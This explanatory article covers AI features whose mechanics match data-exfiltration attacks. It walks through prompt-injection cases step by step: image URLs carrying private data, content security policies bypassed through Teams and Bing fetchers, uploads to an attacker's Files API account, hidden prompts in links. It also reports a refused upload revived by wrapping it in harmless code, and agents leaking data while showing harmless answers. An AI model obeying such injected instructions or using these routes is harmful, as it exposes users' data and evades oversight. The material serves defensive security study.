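# Legitimate AI features that share their mechanics with attacks

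## What does it mean for a feature and an attack to use the same mechanics?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can show pictures and links, open web pages, read and upload files, and send messages for their users. Most of these features work by sending something to a computer that belongs to someone else, which is also how a thief would get data out. An attacker who can influence an assistant, for instance by planting text in a page it reads, can steal data with an ordinary page fetch or email and needs no special break-in code. Security engineers therefore cannot just block a list of bad actions, because users want nearly every action that would be on it.

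### Agents and tool calls

A language model by itself only produces text. An AI agent combines a language model with software that lets it take actions, such as opening web pages or sending email. The model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests, like "fetch this address", that the software carries out.

Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* describes the cycle. The developer sends the model the user's message along with a description of the available tools and their inputs. If the model's reply contains a tool call, the software runs the operation and sends the result back as part of the conversation. The model may then make more calls before it gives a final answer or stops for some other reason. Some tools run on the developer's machines, while others, including web search and page fetching, run on Anthropic's servers, where several rounds can pass before the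 developer's program receives anything.

Two details of this cycle matter for security. The software that carries out a call receives a tool name and some inputs, but no reliable record of why the model made the call. The results of earlier calls also sit in the same conversation as the user's instructions, so a page the agent reads at one step can influence what it does at the next. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that in conventional applications, permission attaches to a logged-in user and a particular transaction. With an agent, planning steps, retrieved documents and model-written inputs can come between the user's request and the action.

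### What a web address gives away

In the terms of Mozilla's *What is a URL?*, the address `example.com/car_search/London` has a domain, `example.com`, which identifies the site's server, and a path, `/car_search/London`. Paths once matched the location of a file on the server, but now they mostly mean whatever the site's owner chooses. Many addresses also have a query after a question mark, which holds named values such as `city=London`. Some end with a # sign and a marker for a spot within the page. Browsers send the path and the query to the server with every request, but not the marker.

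The server receives the text even if it has no page at that path and replies with an error. Its owner can usually look the text up later, because sites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, as OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains. Requesting an address therefore also sends the site's owner a short message. The user may never notice this, because software also requests addresses in the background, for example to load an image.

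None of this is a fault in the web. Varnish Cache's *rfc9110 Varnish source references*, a copy of the HTTP standard that governs such requests, says that addresses are "intended to be shared, not secured" and that it is unwise to put sensitive or identifying information in them. Sites can instead send what the user typed in the body of the request, but according to the standard this interferes with caching, the reuse of stored copies of a page. Sites still put search terms in addresses because it is useful.

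### The same search, twice

In an example from OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT generated links*, a user who lives in London asks ChatGPT where to find cars to buy in the area. ChatGPT takes the city from the conversation and answers with a link to `example.com/car_search/London`. Opening the link may help the user find a car, and it also discloses to the car-search company that the user lives in London. The company needs the city to show local cars, so the disclosure is part of how the feature works.

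Now suppose the same user asks an agent to summarise an article on an unrelated site. The article contains an instruction, perhaps in type too small for a person to notice, to open the car-search site with the reader's home city at the end of the address. If the model follows it, the software requests `/car_search/London` from example.com. A browser might add a line naming the page the visitor came from, but an agent's fetching tool need not, so when the same software sends both this request and the legitimate one, they can match byte for byte. In that case, inspecting the requests cannot show which one came from the attack.

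The differences lie outside the mechanics, starting with whether the user or the article's writer asked for the search. The user who wanted a car would presumably agree to a car company learning the city, while the user who wanted a summary has no reason to. Privacy researchers have a theory for this kind of judgement called contextual integrity, which evaluates a flow of information by the norms of its setting.

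The two cases differ in who receives the data, even though identical requests go to the same server, because a domain name does not reveal who reads the logs or why. In the first case, example.com is a business that the user has some reason to deal with. In the second, the article's writer may own example.com, and the car search may exist only to collect cities.

Attacks are often easier to recognize than this. In OpenAI's example of a hostile request, the domain belongs to the attacker and the query contains the private value, so the URL offers a clue. A home city is not very secret, but a URL can just as easily contain an email address or a document title.

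The point extends beyond car searches. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined two collections of test attacks on agents, AgentDojo and WASP. For each of the 45 attack tasks, one of the researchers tried to write a situation in which a genuine user would want the same action, and succeeded every time. A visa application through an agency, for example, may require sending someone's passport and bank details to an outside email address. A house buyer might move $30,000 in amounts under $10,000 to keep within a daily transfer limit. Some of the situations are harder to imagine, such as a user forwarding a Facebook security code to a trusted partner, and the exercise doesn't estimate how often people ask for such things. An unusual action can still deserve suspicion, but the 45 examples show that a rule blocking these actions outright would sometimes block an honest user.

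### Prompt injection and exfiltration

The planted instruction in the article is a prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines as instructions placed in external content to make the model do something the user did not ask for. Exfiltration means sending private data to a party who should not have it. The two are separate, though they often occur together. In one example from OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025), hidden text in an apartment listing leads an assistant to recommend that apartment whatever the user's criteria, and no data is exfiltrated. In another, a user asks an agent to deal with the night's emails, and one of the emails gets the agent to find the user's bank statements and send them to the attacker.

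Injection works because language models follow instructions in the text they take in and cannot reliably rank those instructions by where they came from. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that the user's request and the content of a web page end up in one sequence of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. A developer can add a warning against obeying outsiders, but the warning is more text in the same sequence.

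Injected text can look like an ordinary message to a person. OpenAI reproduces an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. It was a friendly email about restructuring materials that listed a few office chores and mentioned in passing that the reader's assistant had full authorization to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. The attack worked half the time in testing.

Models have become harder to fool, and OpenAI states that most of the exfiltration attempts it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, a security vendor with an interest in the matter, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon.

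A company may also use prompt injection to guard its website. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), Alibaba Cloud had been sending AI agents prompts designed to obtain local data and the agents' operating instructions. The company used the prompts as one of its measures against abuse and now says it will stop. An attacker would use the same method, and in both cases the people whose agents receive the prompts have not asked for them.

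### The confused deputy

This problem long predates language models. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates other programs into runnable form, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a file there, so the company had given it permission to write to that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

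Hardy considers the obvious fixes, and they fail in ways familiar to anyone who has tried to filter an agent's actions. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send it elsewhere. It could refuse to write it to SYSX, but someone with proper access to SYSX might want it there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files. Each permission the engineers added to the system's rules opened a security hole, and each restriction broke a legitimate program. The last time Hardy wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

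He attributed the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the company and the user, and no way to indicate which one it was using for a given file. He favoured using capabilities, which are tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would have no capability for it, and so couldn't give the compiler one.

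Siu and colleagues describe prompt injection through outside content as the same problem in agent form: the agent uses its own authority to carry out a request from a source that has none. In the London example, the article's writer has no access to the user's conversation, but the agent does. However, Hardy's compiler kept the file name separate from its own instructions, while an agent's model does not keep instructions and content apart. David C called language models "inherently confusable" deputies in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025. On this view, engineers can cure the classical problem, but with a language model they can only reduce the likelihood and the damage.

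### Three ordinary features and no bug to fix

According to Willison, an agent is exposed to data theft if it has access to private data, takes in content that an attacker could have written, and has some way to send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Each of the three is a normal selling point. An agent that reads email has the first two from the start, because an inbox holds private messages and anyone can send to it. The ways to send data out are nearly limitless, since any tool that can request a URL can do it.

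The honest car search may also have all three parts of the trifecta: the user's city, web pages written by strangers, and a request to an outside site. So the trifecta can be used to identify agents that an attacker could exploit, but not to decide whether a particular request is an attack. OpenAI's engineers use a related scheme in which an attacker needs both a "source", which is a way to influence the system, and a "sink", which OpenAI describes as a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

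An ordinary software bug is different, and the standard comparison is SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. If a careless website pastes whatever a visitor types into a search box straight into a database command, the visitor can type text that the database will run as a command. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the visitor's text separately so that the database never interprets it as an instruction. The search box still works as it did before. The HTTP standard describes this type of flaw as "extremely common, in spite of being easy to prevent", whereas David C considers it rare on websites today but does not dispute the cure.

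Agents have no equivalent so far, and vendors tend to fix vulnerabilities by restricting the feature. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* describes a case from July 2026. Claude's page-fetching tool would not open addresses that the model had composed itself, but it would follow links in pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site on which an agent could spell out information by following links one letter at a time, and obtained a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic stopped the leak by preventing the tool from following links in fetched pages, which also removed an ordinary way of reading the web.

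Similar trade-offs will probably be needed for some time. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, the journalist Beatrice Nolan (2025) reported that OpenAI thinks prompt injection may never be fully solved, and that experts describe the risks as "a feature not a bug". OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams, which nobody expects to eliminate.

### Four signals

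If the action alone doesn't show whether it is part of a feature or an attack, a defender can still check the address, what text the model read and how it influenced the action, who, if anyone, authorized the action, and whether the user consented.

The address is the easiest of these to check. Before an agent fetches a page automatically, OpenAI checks whether a crawler with no access to anyone's conversations has already seen that exact address on the public web. An address that contains someone's bank balance is unlikely to pass this check, but one that ends in "London" might well pass.

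Text filters look for wording that resembles an injected instruction, and related methods estimate which part of the input caused an action. Outside influence is imperfect evidence of an attack, because users often want it. If a user asks an agent to try whichever car site an article recommends, the article should determine the address. *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) measured this influence in 29 legitimate agent decisions. Evidence from the user's side dominated in 75.0% of cases where the user had supplied the value an action needed, but in only 16.7% of cases where the agent had to get the value from a tool. The sample is small, but it shows that a legitimate action can have mostly outside causes.

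Authority concerns who is entitled to give an order. Siu and colleagues propose that a system check at every step who issued the command, whether the overall task is permitted, whether the action serves that task, and whether the information may go where the action would send it. The London request from the article fails this test because a web page is not entitled to command the agent. But the software can apply the test only if it knows the command came from the page, and the model's input is a single sequence of tokens that doesn't record this.

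That leaves the user's consent. When ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation, OpenAI either blocks it or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. A user who wanted a summary and is instead asked about a car search in London has a fair chance of noticing that something is wrong. This works only if they read the question, and OpenAI warns that frequent alerts can train people to click through without thinking.

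## How can showing an image or a link preview leak private data?

An assistant that asks its user before sending data to another company may still load a picture without asking, and the picture's address can contain the same data. Researchers reported such leaks in ChatGPT and Bing Chat in the spring of 2023, and were still finding new versions in Microsoft's products in 2026.

### From text to request

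Because a language model produces only text, it shows a picture by writing a reference to one. Many chat products use Markdown, a notation that uses punctuation to indicate formatting. In Markdown, `![Map of London](example.com/maps/london.png)` means "show the picture at this address and describe it as a map of London". The chat app converts the reference into an image tag in HTML, the language of web pages. The user's browser then requests the picture from that address without waiting for a click. The server at example.com returns the picture and usually logs the requested address.

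To steal data this way, an attacker plants instructions that make the model write an address on the attacker's server with private data at the end. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this against Microsoft's assistant in *Bing Chat*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. He put the instructions in the text of a web page the user was viewing, and notes that a comment or an advertisement on the page would be enough. He told the model to write a short summary of the page and the conversation, plus any passwords on the page, in base64, which makes text unreadable at a glance. He also told it to wait two turns before displaying the image, to show how much control an attacker would have.

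The victim may not notice the picture. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* (Willison, 2023) reports that Roman Samoilenko, who found the same leak in ChatGPT, used a single-pixel image. The attack also needs no malware on the victim's computer, because the chat app and the browser treat the attacker's picture like any other.

People want this feature for product photos, maps, pictures from cited pages and charts. Loading a chart is especially hard to tell from data theft. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* explains that services such as QuickChart and Mermaid.ink draw a diagram from a definition contained in the image's address. So if a user asks for a chart of their household spending, an assistant that relies on such a service sends the figures to an outside company in a long encoded address. trackr.live expects chart services to be the biggest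 source of false alarms for anyone searching network logs for leaks, though it gives no measurements.

### The 2023 reports

Samoilenko found the ChatGPT leak at the end of March 2023, and Rehberger found it independently a few days later. Rehberger reported it to Microsoft on 8 April and to OpenAI on 9 April.

Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June that it had fixed Bing Chat, although Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* dates the fix to May. As far as he could tell from outside, the main change was a content security policy, a rule sent with a web page that limits the sites from which the browser can load images and other resources. The policy allowed images from four Microsoft addresses so that Bing Chat could still show pictures it had created for the user. An injected instruction could still make the model write the attacker's image reference,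 but the browser would not request the image.

OpenAI replied that image Markdown was a feature and that it planned no changes, according to Rehberger's May 2023 post *ChatGPT Plugins*. The feature did work as designed, but plugins were increasing the risk. In Samoilenko's attack, the user had to copy text from a website that secretly added instructions to it, then paste the text into ChatGPT. Plugins, which OpenAI was then introducing, let ChatGPT read web pages and video transcripts by itself, so an attacker could put the instructions there. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* adds that more and more plugins depended on image loading, which would make a later fix harder.

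In December 2023, OpenAI introduced its first address check. Before showing an image, ChatGPT's web app sent the image's address to an OpenAI service, which replied whether it was safe. OpenAI did not publish the criteria, whereas anyone can read a content security policy in their browser. For Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability*, Rehberger tested 36 image addresses, one for each letter and digit, and nine loaded. An attacker could still spell out some words one image at a time, though slowly and conspicuously. Because the check ran in the web app, the iPhone app remained vulnerable to the original attack. OpenAI later added a check against pages that its crawler has seen.

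Loading an image can reveal information about the user even when the image's address contains no private data. The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that the security company Permiso had found ChatGPT loading outside images planted in pages it had just summarised. The page's author could learn the user's IP address, which identifies their internet connection, and details of their browser. Any website receives this information when someone opens it directly, but a user who asks ChatGPT for a summary might not expect the site to receive it. The planted image could also be a QR code leading to a fraudulent page.

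Companies still disagree about whether the basic leak is a flaw. By 2024 it had been found in products including Google Bard, Amazon Q and GitHub Copilot Chat, according to Willison's *GitHub Copilot Chat*, and GitHub fixed its product. But Willison also records that when a researcher reported the leak in Google's coding tool Antigravity in November 2025, Google classed it as intended behaviour. Google's page for bug hunters also listed data exfiltration from Antigravity as a known issue that the company was working to fix.

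### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, part of a company that sells AI security products, found that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee a single email. They named the vulnerability EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711.

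The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything. When they asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email as background, along with confidential documents, and follow the email's instructions. To make retrieval more likely, the researchers wrote a long email that repeated the instructions under headings on common office topics, such as leave of absence.

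*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the attack got past each of Microsoft's several defences. One was a classifier meant to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. It let the email through because the email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI.

Another filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing them. Markdown also lets a writer put a label in the text and give the address further down, like a footnote, and the filter missed links and images written this way. The researchers first used this to show a link that the employee would have to click, then switched to an image, which the browser would request automatically.

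The content security policy should have blocked that request, because the attacker's server was not among the roughly thirty destinations it permitted. But one permitted Microsoft Teams address would fetch any other address passed to it. The browser requested the picture from Teams, and a Teams server then contacted the attacker's server, using an address that contained the stolen data. The policy could not prevent this because it controls only the browser's requests. Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have exposed the email, so the attacker wrote in it that the "recipient" must never mention it, for compliance reasons.

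According to the timeline in *EchoLeak* (2025), Microsoft deployed a full fix on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. Ravia reports that Microsoft found no affected customers.

Microsoft (2025) divides its defences against prompt injection into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. Its classifiers are probabilistic, and it counts the blocking of image leaks after Rehberger's report as deterministic. Such a guarantee can be narrow. A content security policy can guarantee that the browser won't contact an unlisted site, but EchoLeak didn't require the browser to contact one.

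### SearchLeak

A year later, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another way to leak data from Microsoft 365 Copilot (CVE-2026-42824). Copilot's search page for businesses accepted a query in its web address, and Copilot treated the query as instructions, so an attacker could put a prompt in a link. The link led to a genuine Microsoft site, so there was no obvious reason for link-screening tools to block it. When the victim clicked, Copilot searched their mailbox and wrote an image tag whose address contained the subject line of an email, which in Varonis' example included a security code.

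Microsoft filtered dangerous HTML in Copilot's answers by wrapping each answer in a code block, which makes a browser display an image tag as text instead of loading the image. But the filter ran only after Copilot had finished writing, while the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and requested the image as soon as the tag appeared. Showing an answer as the model writes it is convenient for the user, but here it let the attack get past the filter.

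The content security policy again failed to block the request, because it allowed images from Bing. Bing's search-by-image feature accepts the address of a picture, and Bing's servers then fetch the picture. The victim's browser therefore contacted Bing, which contacted the attacker's server. Bing's main site had also been one of the four approved addresses in the 2023 fix for Bing Chat. The subject line was sent as plain text with underscores for spaces, so a detector that looked for encoded data would have missed it.

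Microsoft's advisory of 4 June 2026, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, rates the flaw as critical, with a score of 6.5 out of 10. It says Microsoft had already fully mitigated the flaw and records no exploitation.

### Link previews

In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, Microsoft ran both the assistant and the page that displayed its answers. Many people now talk to agents through messaging apps such as Slack and Telegram, where another company controls how messages are displayed. When a message contains a link, these apps fetch the linked page to show a title, snippet or picture from it. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, pointed out that an agent compromised by prompt injection could use this link preview to leak data.

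An agent can leak private data through a link preview just by replying with a link to the attacker's server that has the data in its address. Normally the user would have to click the link before the attacker received anything, but with previews on, the messaging app requests the address as soon as the message arrives. A content security policy on the AI company's website can't block this request, because it comes from the messaging app.

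In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reported that OpenClaw, a popular agent, was exposed in this way under its default settings for Telegram. PromptArmor set up a site where people could test their own combinations of agent and app, and published a log entry in which a preview request had delivered a name and an API key (a password that programs use). PromptArmor believes many other agents are affected but gives no figures.

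The sender can prevent the leak by turning off link previews, if the messaging app allows it. Slack lets a program turn off previews for the links in a message it posts, and OpenClaw has a one-line setting that does the same on Telegram. With that setting, the test site no longer received the data, although a user can still leak it by clicking the link. PromptArmor would like messaging apps to offer the choice for each channel, so that people could keep previews in conversations without an agent.

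### Copilot Cowork

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is an agent that works across a user's email, files and Teams messages. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks permission before sending an email or posting in Teams. In May 2026 PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that Cowork did not ask when the recipient was its own user. Even a message that only the user receives could disclose data to others, because it could contain images from outside websites, and opening it in Outlook or Teams could trigger requests to those sites.

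In PromptArmor's test, the user had uploaded a skill, which is a file of reusable instructions for the agent. Five of its 81 lines were an injection. When the user asked for a recap of the week's work, Cowork collected download links for the user's recent files and put them into image addresses in a Teams message to the user. Anyone with one of these links could download the file without logging in. When the user opened the message, the links went to the attacker.

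The attack worked in all five trials. With Claude Opus 4.7 selected, Cowork found and leaked more documents than it did on the automatic setting, which sometimes chose a weaker model. Five trials are little evidence of how often other injections would succeed, but the attack did not depend on an unusual failure. PromptArmor describes it as a risk of the design, which combines capabilities that are each harmless alone.

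Administrators can reduce the damage by blocking downloads of sensitive files, but the people who work with those files can then view them only in a browser, and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel.

### Who can stop the request

The most complete remedy for image leaks is to load no outside images. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) says that Gemini filters the model's answers with a sanitizer, which identifies images at outside addresses and does not display them. Google concludes that EchoLeak's image leak would not work on Gemini. The company that runs the assistant has to apply this remedy, and its users lose photos from the web and charts drawn by outside services. Gemini also replaces links that Google considers unsafe with the words "suspicious link removed".

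A rule about displaying images doesn't stop an assistant from contacting a server in other ways. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes how an injection could make Gemini open a web page and, in doing so, send a user's saved information and location to an attacker, despite the protections against image leaks. Google has since changed the tool to prevent this.

A company can instead allow images only from approved sites, as Microsoft did for Bing Chat and GitHub did for Copilot Chat. The company writes the list, and the user's browser can enforce it. Users still see images that the product creates or hosts. However, the company has to know what every approved service does with a request, and other companies' lists have also had security holes. After SearchLeak, Varonis advised security teams to look for any approved site that fetches addresses supplied by users.

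Requiring a click before an image loads keeps every picture available and lets the user refuse. But the user has little basis for deciding, because the address may be a string of unreadable characters and the picture may come with a plausible description. The program that displays the image has to enforce the click, and for Cowork's messages that program is Outlook or Teams rather than the agent. Email programs have dealt with outside images for much longer than AI products have.

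Turning off link previews takes less away from the user, because the link still works. But the messaging app must provide the option, and the agent's developer, or a user who configures their own agent, must use it.

Customers of a hosted assistant often have no such choice. According to Ravia, no administrator setting or user behaviour could have prevented EchoLeak, and Cowork users could not require approval for messages to themselves.

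## How do page fetches, file uploads and other tool calls serve both users and attackers?

An assistant that loads no outside images can still send data out through tools that fetch pages, upload files or send emails. Reading a local file or saving a memory sends nothing out by itself, but a file can give an attacker something to steal, and a memory can give them lasting influence over the assistant.

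### Fetching a page

When a user asks for a summary of an article, the agent's software sends the article's server a GET request, the kind a browser uses to open a page. Programmers call these requests read-only because they should not change anything on the server. But the server receives the requested address, including any private information the model wrote into it.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes a test on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant. A planted prompt told Copilot to find the sender of the latest message in the user's Gmail account, add that person's email address to the end of a web address, and summarise the page there. Copilot routinely summarises web pages for users, and according to Varonis, this request looked the same as the others on the network.

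A fetch also returns text that the model reads, so a single request can send private data out and bring back an attacker's next instruction.

In *Silent Egress* (2026), Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay measured how often a planted instruction makes an agent leak a secret when a user asks for a summary. They ran everything on their own machines, with an agent that used Qwen2.5 7B, an open model small enough for a good home computer. In every run, the user asked the agent to summarise a page. The agent's software fetched the page and added its title, description and text to the model's input, which already contained an invented secret. The page contained an instruction to send that secret to a collection server.

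The researchers tried four places in the page, two ways of reaching it (directly or through redirects) and two ways of sending the secret (whole or in four pieces). They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for 480 runs in total. The agent contacted the collection server in 423 of them, or 88%, which the abstract gives as about 0.89. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer the user saw was harmless, so a check on the answer would have missed the leak.

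Splitting the secret made the leak harder to spot but less reliable. The first request contained recognisable secret data in 97% of runs when the agent sent the secret whole, compared with 26% when it sent the secret in pieces. Part of that drop comes from failed attacks. On average across the paper's results, the agent contacted the server in 99% of runs with a whole secret and 77% with a split one. The paper also reports 16% for the first three requests, which can't be right, since a run that leaks in its first request has also leaked within its first three. The results don't show how often all four pieces arrived, which is what would matter to an attacker.

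In 120 control runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the collection server, which is good evidence that the injections caused the leaks. But this result does little to show that a defender could recognise a leak from network traffic, because nothing the control users asked for required a request to an unfamiliar site.

Lan and colleagues also tested defences against one version of the attack, running each 30 times. A warning in the model's instructions to ignore commands from web pages reduced the leak rate from 100% to 67%, and labelling the page's text as untrusted made no difference. A list of approved sites stopped every leak, though the list did not include the attacker's site.

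We can't infer much about commercial agents from the 88% figure. The secret was in plain view and the model had only minimal instructions, which Lan and colleagues acknowledge favoured the attacker. However, they used simple attack text, and they argue that more capable models might follow injected instructions more faithfully. By contrast, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. The two tests used different attacks, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap is very large. I expect the finding about visible answers to apply better to commercial agents, because any agent can make a tool call without mentioning it.

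### Reading a local file

A coding agent has to read a developer's files to be useful. Reading alone reveals nothing to outsiders, but an agent that can also fetch web pages can leak the secrets it reads.

In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined eight widely used coding agents, which they labelled A1 to A8 because the vendors were still dealing with the researchers' reports. Coding agents normally work in a workspace, the folder that holds the current project. A developer might want an agent to read files outside it, such as a settings file that several projects share. Three of the eight agents would read outside files without asking, and those files could include the keys that developers use to log in to other machines.

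Four of the agents had a built-in tool for fetching pages, and only A4 used it without asking the user for approval. By default, A4 also gave the model the contents of the user's open files, so an attacker could plant an instruction that made the agent send them out. A1 always asked before using its own fetch tool, but it let add-ons decide whether their tools would ask. Microsoft's Web Search add-on did not ask, and neither did six others among the ten most installed add-ons that offered tools.

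In four of the eight agents, Lee and colleagues could combine such gaps to steal files from anywhere on the computer without the user's approval. Some vendors replied that behaviour the researchers had reported was intended.

The paper keeps its agents anonymous, so readers can't check whether A4 now asks. Current documentation for other agents suggests that asking is common. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, can run several companies' agents. According to its *Manage approvals and permissions* page, OpenAI's coding agent Codex asks by default before it uses the internet or anything outside the workspace. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at first asked before any network access. Anthropic later added a sandbox, a restricted environment that blocks the network by default, so that the agent could interrupt people less.

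GitHub Copilot's fetch tool in VS Code also needs approval for a site, but according to VS Code's security guidance, this approval covers only contacting the site, and the user isn't asked to review the response before the model reads it. An older version of the agent, now deprecated, had separate controls for the request and the response, each of which carries its own risk. Approval also depends on the software applying it correctly. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* reports that an earlier version of the tool didn't ask for approval for trusted sites, and that it treated some untrusted addresses as trusted.

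GitHub (2026) turned on browser tools by default for Copilot agents in VS Code in July 2026. The agents can open pages, click and type in a real browser, subject to controls on which sites they may visit. A developer can use this to test a web form, but text typed into a form can leave the computer, just as text in a web address can.

### Sending a message

An agent that drafts and sends routine replies saves its user time, but an attacker can use the same tool to forward the user's mail. A person can judge a message's recipient more easily than a long web address, but people write to strangers at work every day. Even a message to oneself can leak data through the images in it, as PromptArmor's test of Microsoft's Copilot Cowork showed. Checking the logs afterwards may not help either. Anthropic points out that when a poisoned tool result steers an agent into leaking data, the log shows only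 a successful, authorised call.

Messages can also carry instructions to an agent. In February 2026, after a security exercise, Anthropic's staff posted a working attack prompt in the company's internal Slack to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

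### Uploading a file

Claude can write and run code for users, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. The code runs in a sandbox, which Anthropic gave limited internet access in 2025. The default setting, "Package managers only", allowed a short list of sites, mainly sources of ready-made software that programs often need.

The first entry on the list was api.anthropic.com, the address through which programs use Anthropic's services. These include the Files API, which stores files that developers upload for Claude to work on. The API key sent with a file determines which account the file belongs to. Rehberger's *Claude Pirate*, published on Embrace The Red, showed that an attacker could supply their own key.

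In Rehberger's demonstration, the user asked Claude to summarise a document that contained hidden instructions. Claude looked up the user's last conversation, saved it as a file in the sandbox, and uploaded the file to Rehberger's own account. One upload could carry 30 MB, and an attacker could make several. The attack worked on the first try, but Claude then began to refuse, apparently because a visible API key looked suspicious. Rehberger got it working again by surrounding the upload with harmless code.

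Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October 2025. The company closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a matter of model safety. On 30 October it confirmed that such leaks were in scope after all and blamed a mistake in its process. Anthropic's documentation had already warned that Claude could be tricked into sending data out, and advised users to watch it and stop it if it did something unexpected. Rehberger objected that people might assume the default network setting was safe.

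In January 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for office work on the user's own computer. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the same route was still open. In the demonstration, the user gave Cowork a folder of confidential real-estate documents, then uploaded a Word file that appeared to contain instructions for analysing property but had an injection hidden in tiny white text. When the user asked for an analysis, Cowork uploaded a loan estimate with financial details and partial social security numbers to the attacker's account without asking for approval.

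PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for this demonstration. In a separate test, where a developer uploaded a malicious integration guide, it also got the stronger Opus 4.5 to leak customer records. Neither test provides a success rate, but the second shows that the upload route can work against a stronger model too.

According to Anthropic's account of the case, the sandbox worked as designed. Cowork cannot function without api.anthropic.com, so the software that controlled its network traffic had to allow requests to that address. The software checked where the upload was going, but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic now thinks of an approved address as granting the agent everything the site can do, which in this case included storing files in other people's accounts.

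Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a program to the agent's virtual machine, the simulated computer in which Cowork runs its code. The program lets a request through to Anthropic only if it carries the token issued for that session, so it rejects an attacker's key. Anthropic put the check there because its servers could not distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. Rehberger had suggested the same principle in October, that the sandbox should communicate only with the account of the person using it.

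This makes the upload case easier to solve than the London car search. The legitimate and malicious uploads went to the same service by the same method but used different keys, which software can check reliably. Users lose little, since Cowork can still use Anthropic's services under its own token. A developer who wants Cowork to test a program with a separate API key would presumably be blocked.

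### Links that fill in the prompt box

Several assistants accept a prompt in a web address. For example, opening `claude.ai/new?q=hello` starts a new chat with "hello" already in the text box. Websites and other programs use these links as shortcuts, and the user can read the prompt before sending it.

In *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (2026), Elad Luz, a researcher at Oasis Security, describes putting instructions inside HTML tags in the link. The text box hid them, so the user might see only "summarize the news", but Claude received the full text when the user pressed Enter. The instructions became visible in the conversation afterwards, when the damage might already have been done.

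Luz wanted an attack that would work on an ordinary Claude account with no outside services connected. The page-fetching tool was unsuitable because Claude refused suspicious addresses and the tool only became available from the second exchange. He then considered sending the stolen text to Claude as a prompt under the attacker's API key, but Anthropic does not show account holders the prompts sent with their keys. He used the Files API instead, as Rehberger had. The hidden prompt was disguised as a request for help in learning to use the API, and Claude uploaded the text of an earlier conversation about the user's health.

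The attacker still had to get people to open the link. Luz found that addresses beginning with `claude.com/redirect/` forwarded visitors to any site. Google's advertising service checks that the address shown in an ad has the same domain as the link behind it. A forwarding address passed that check, so an ad could display claude.com and lead to the attacker's prompt. Websites use forwarding pages for good reasons, but this one did not check the destination.

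Oasis named the combination Claudy Day. Anthropic had fixed the hidden-text problem by the time Oasis published the report in March 2026. Oasis' summary of the case, Luz's *Claudy Day* (2026), still described the other two problems as being worked on when it was last updated on 27 May. Oasis Security's follow-up, *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme*, reported that Anthropic had since dealt with the advertising route.

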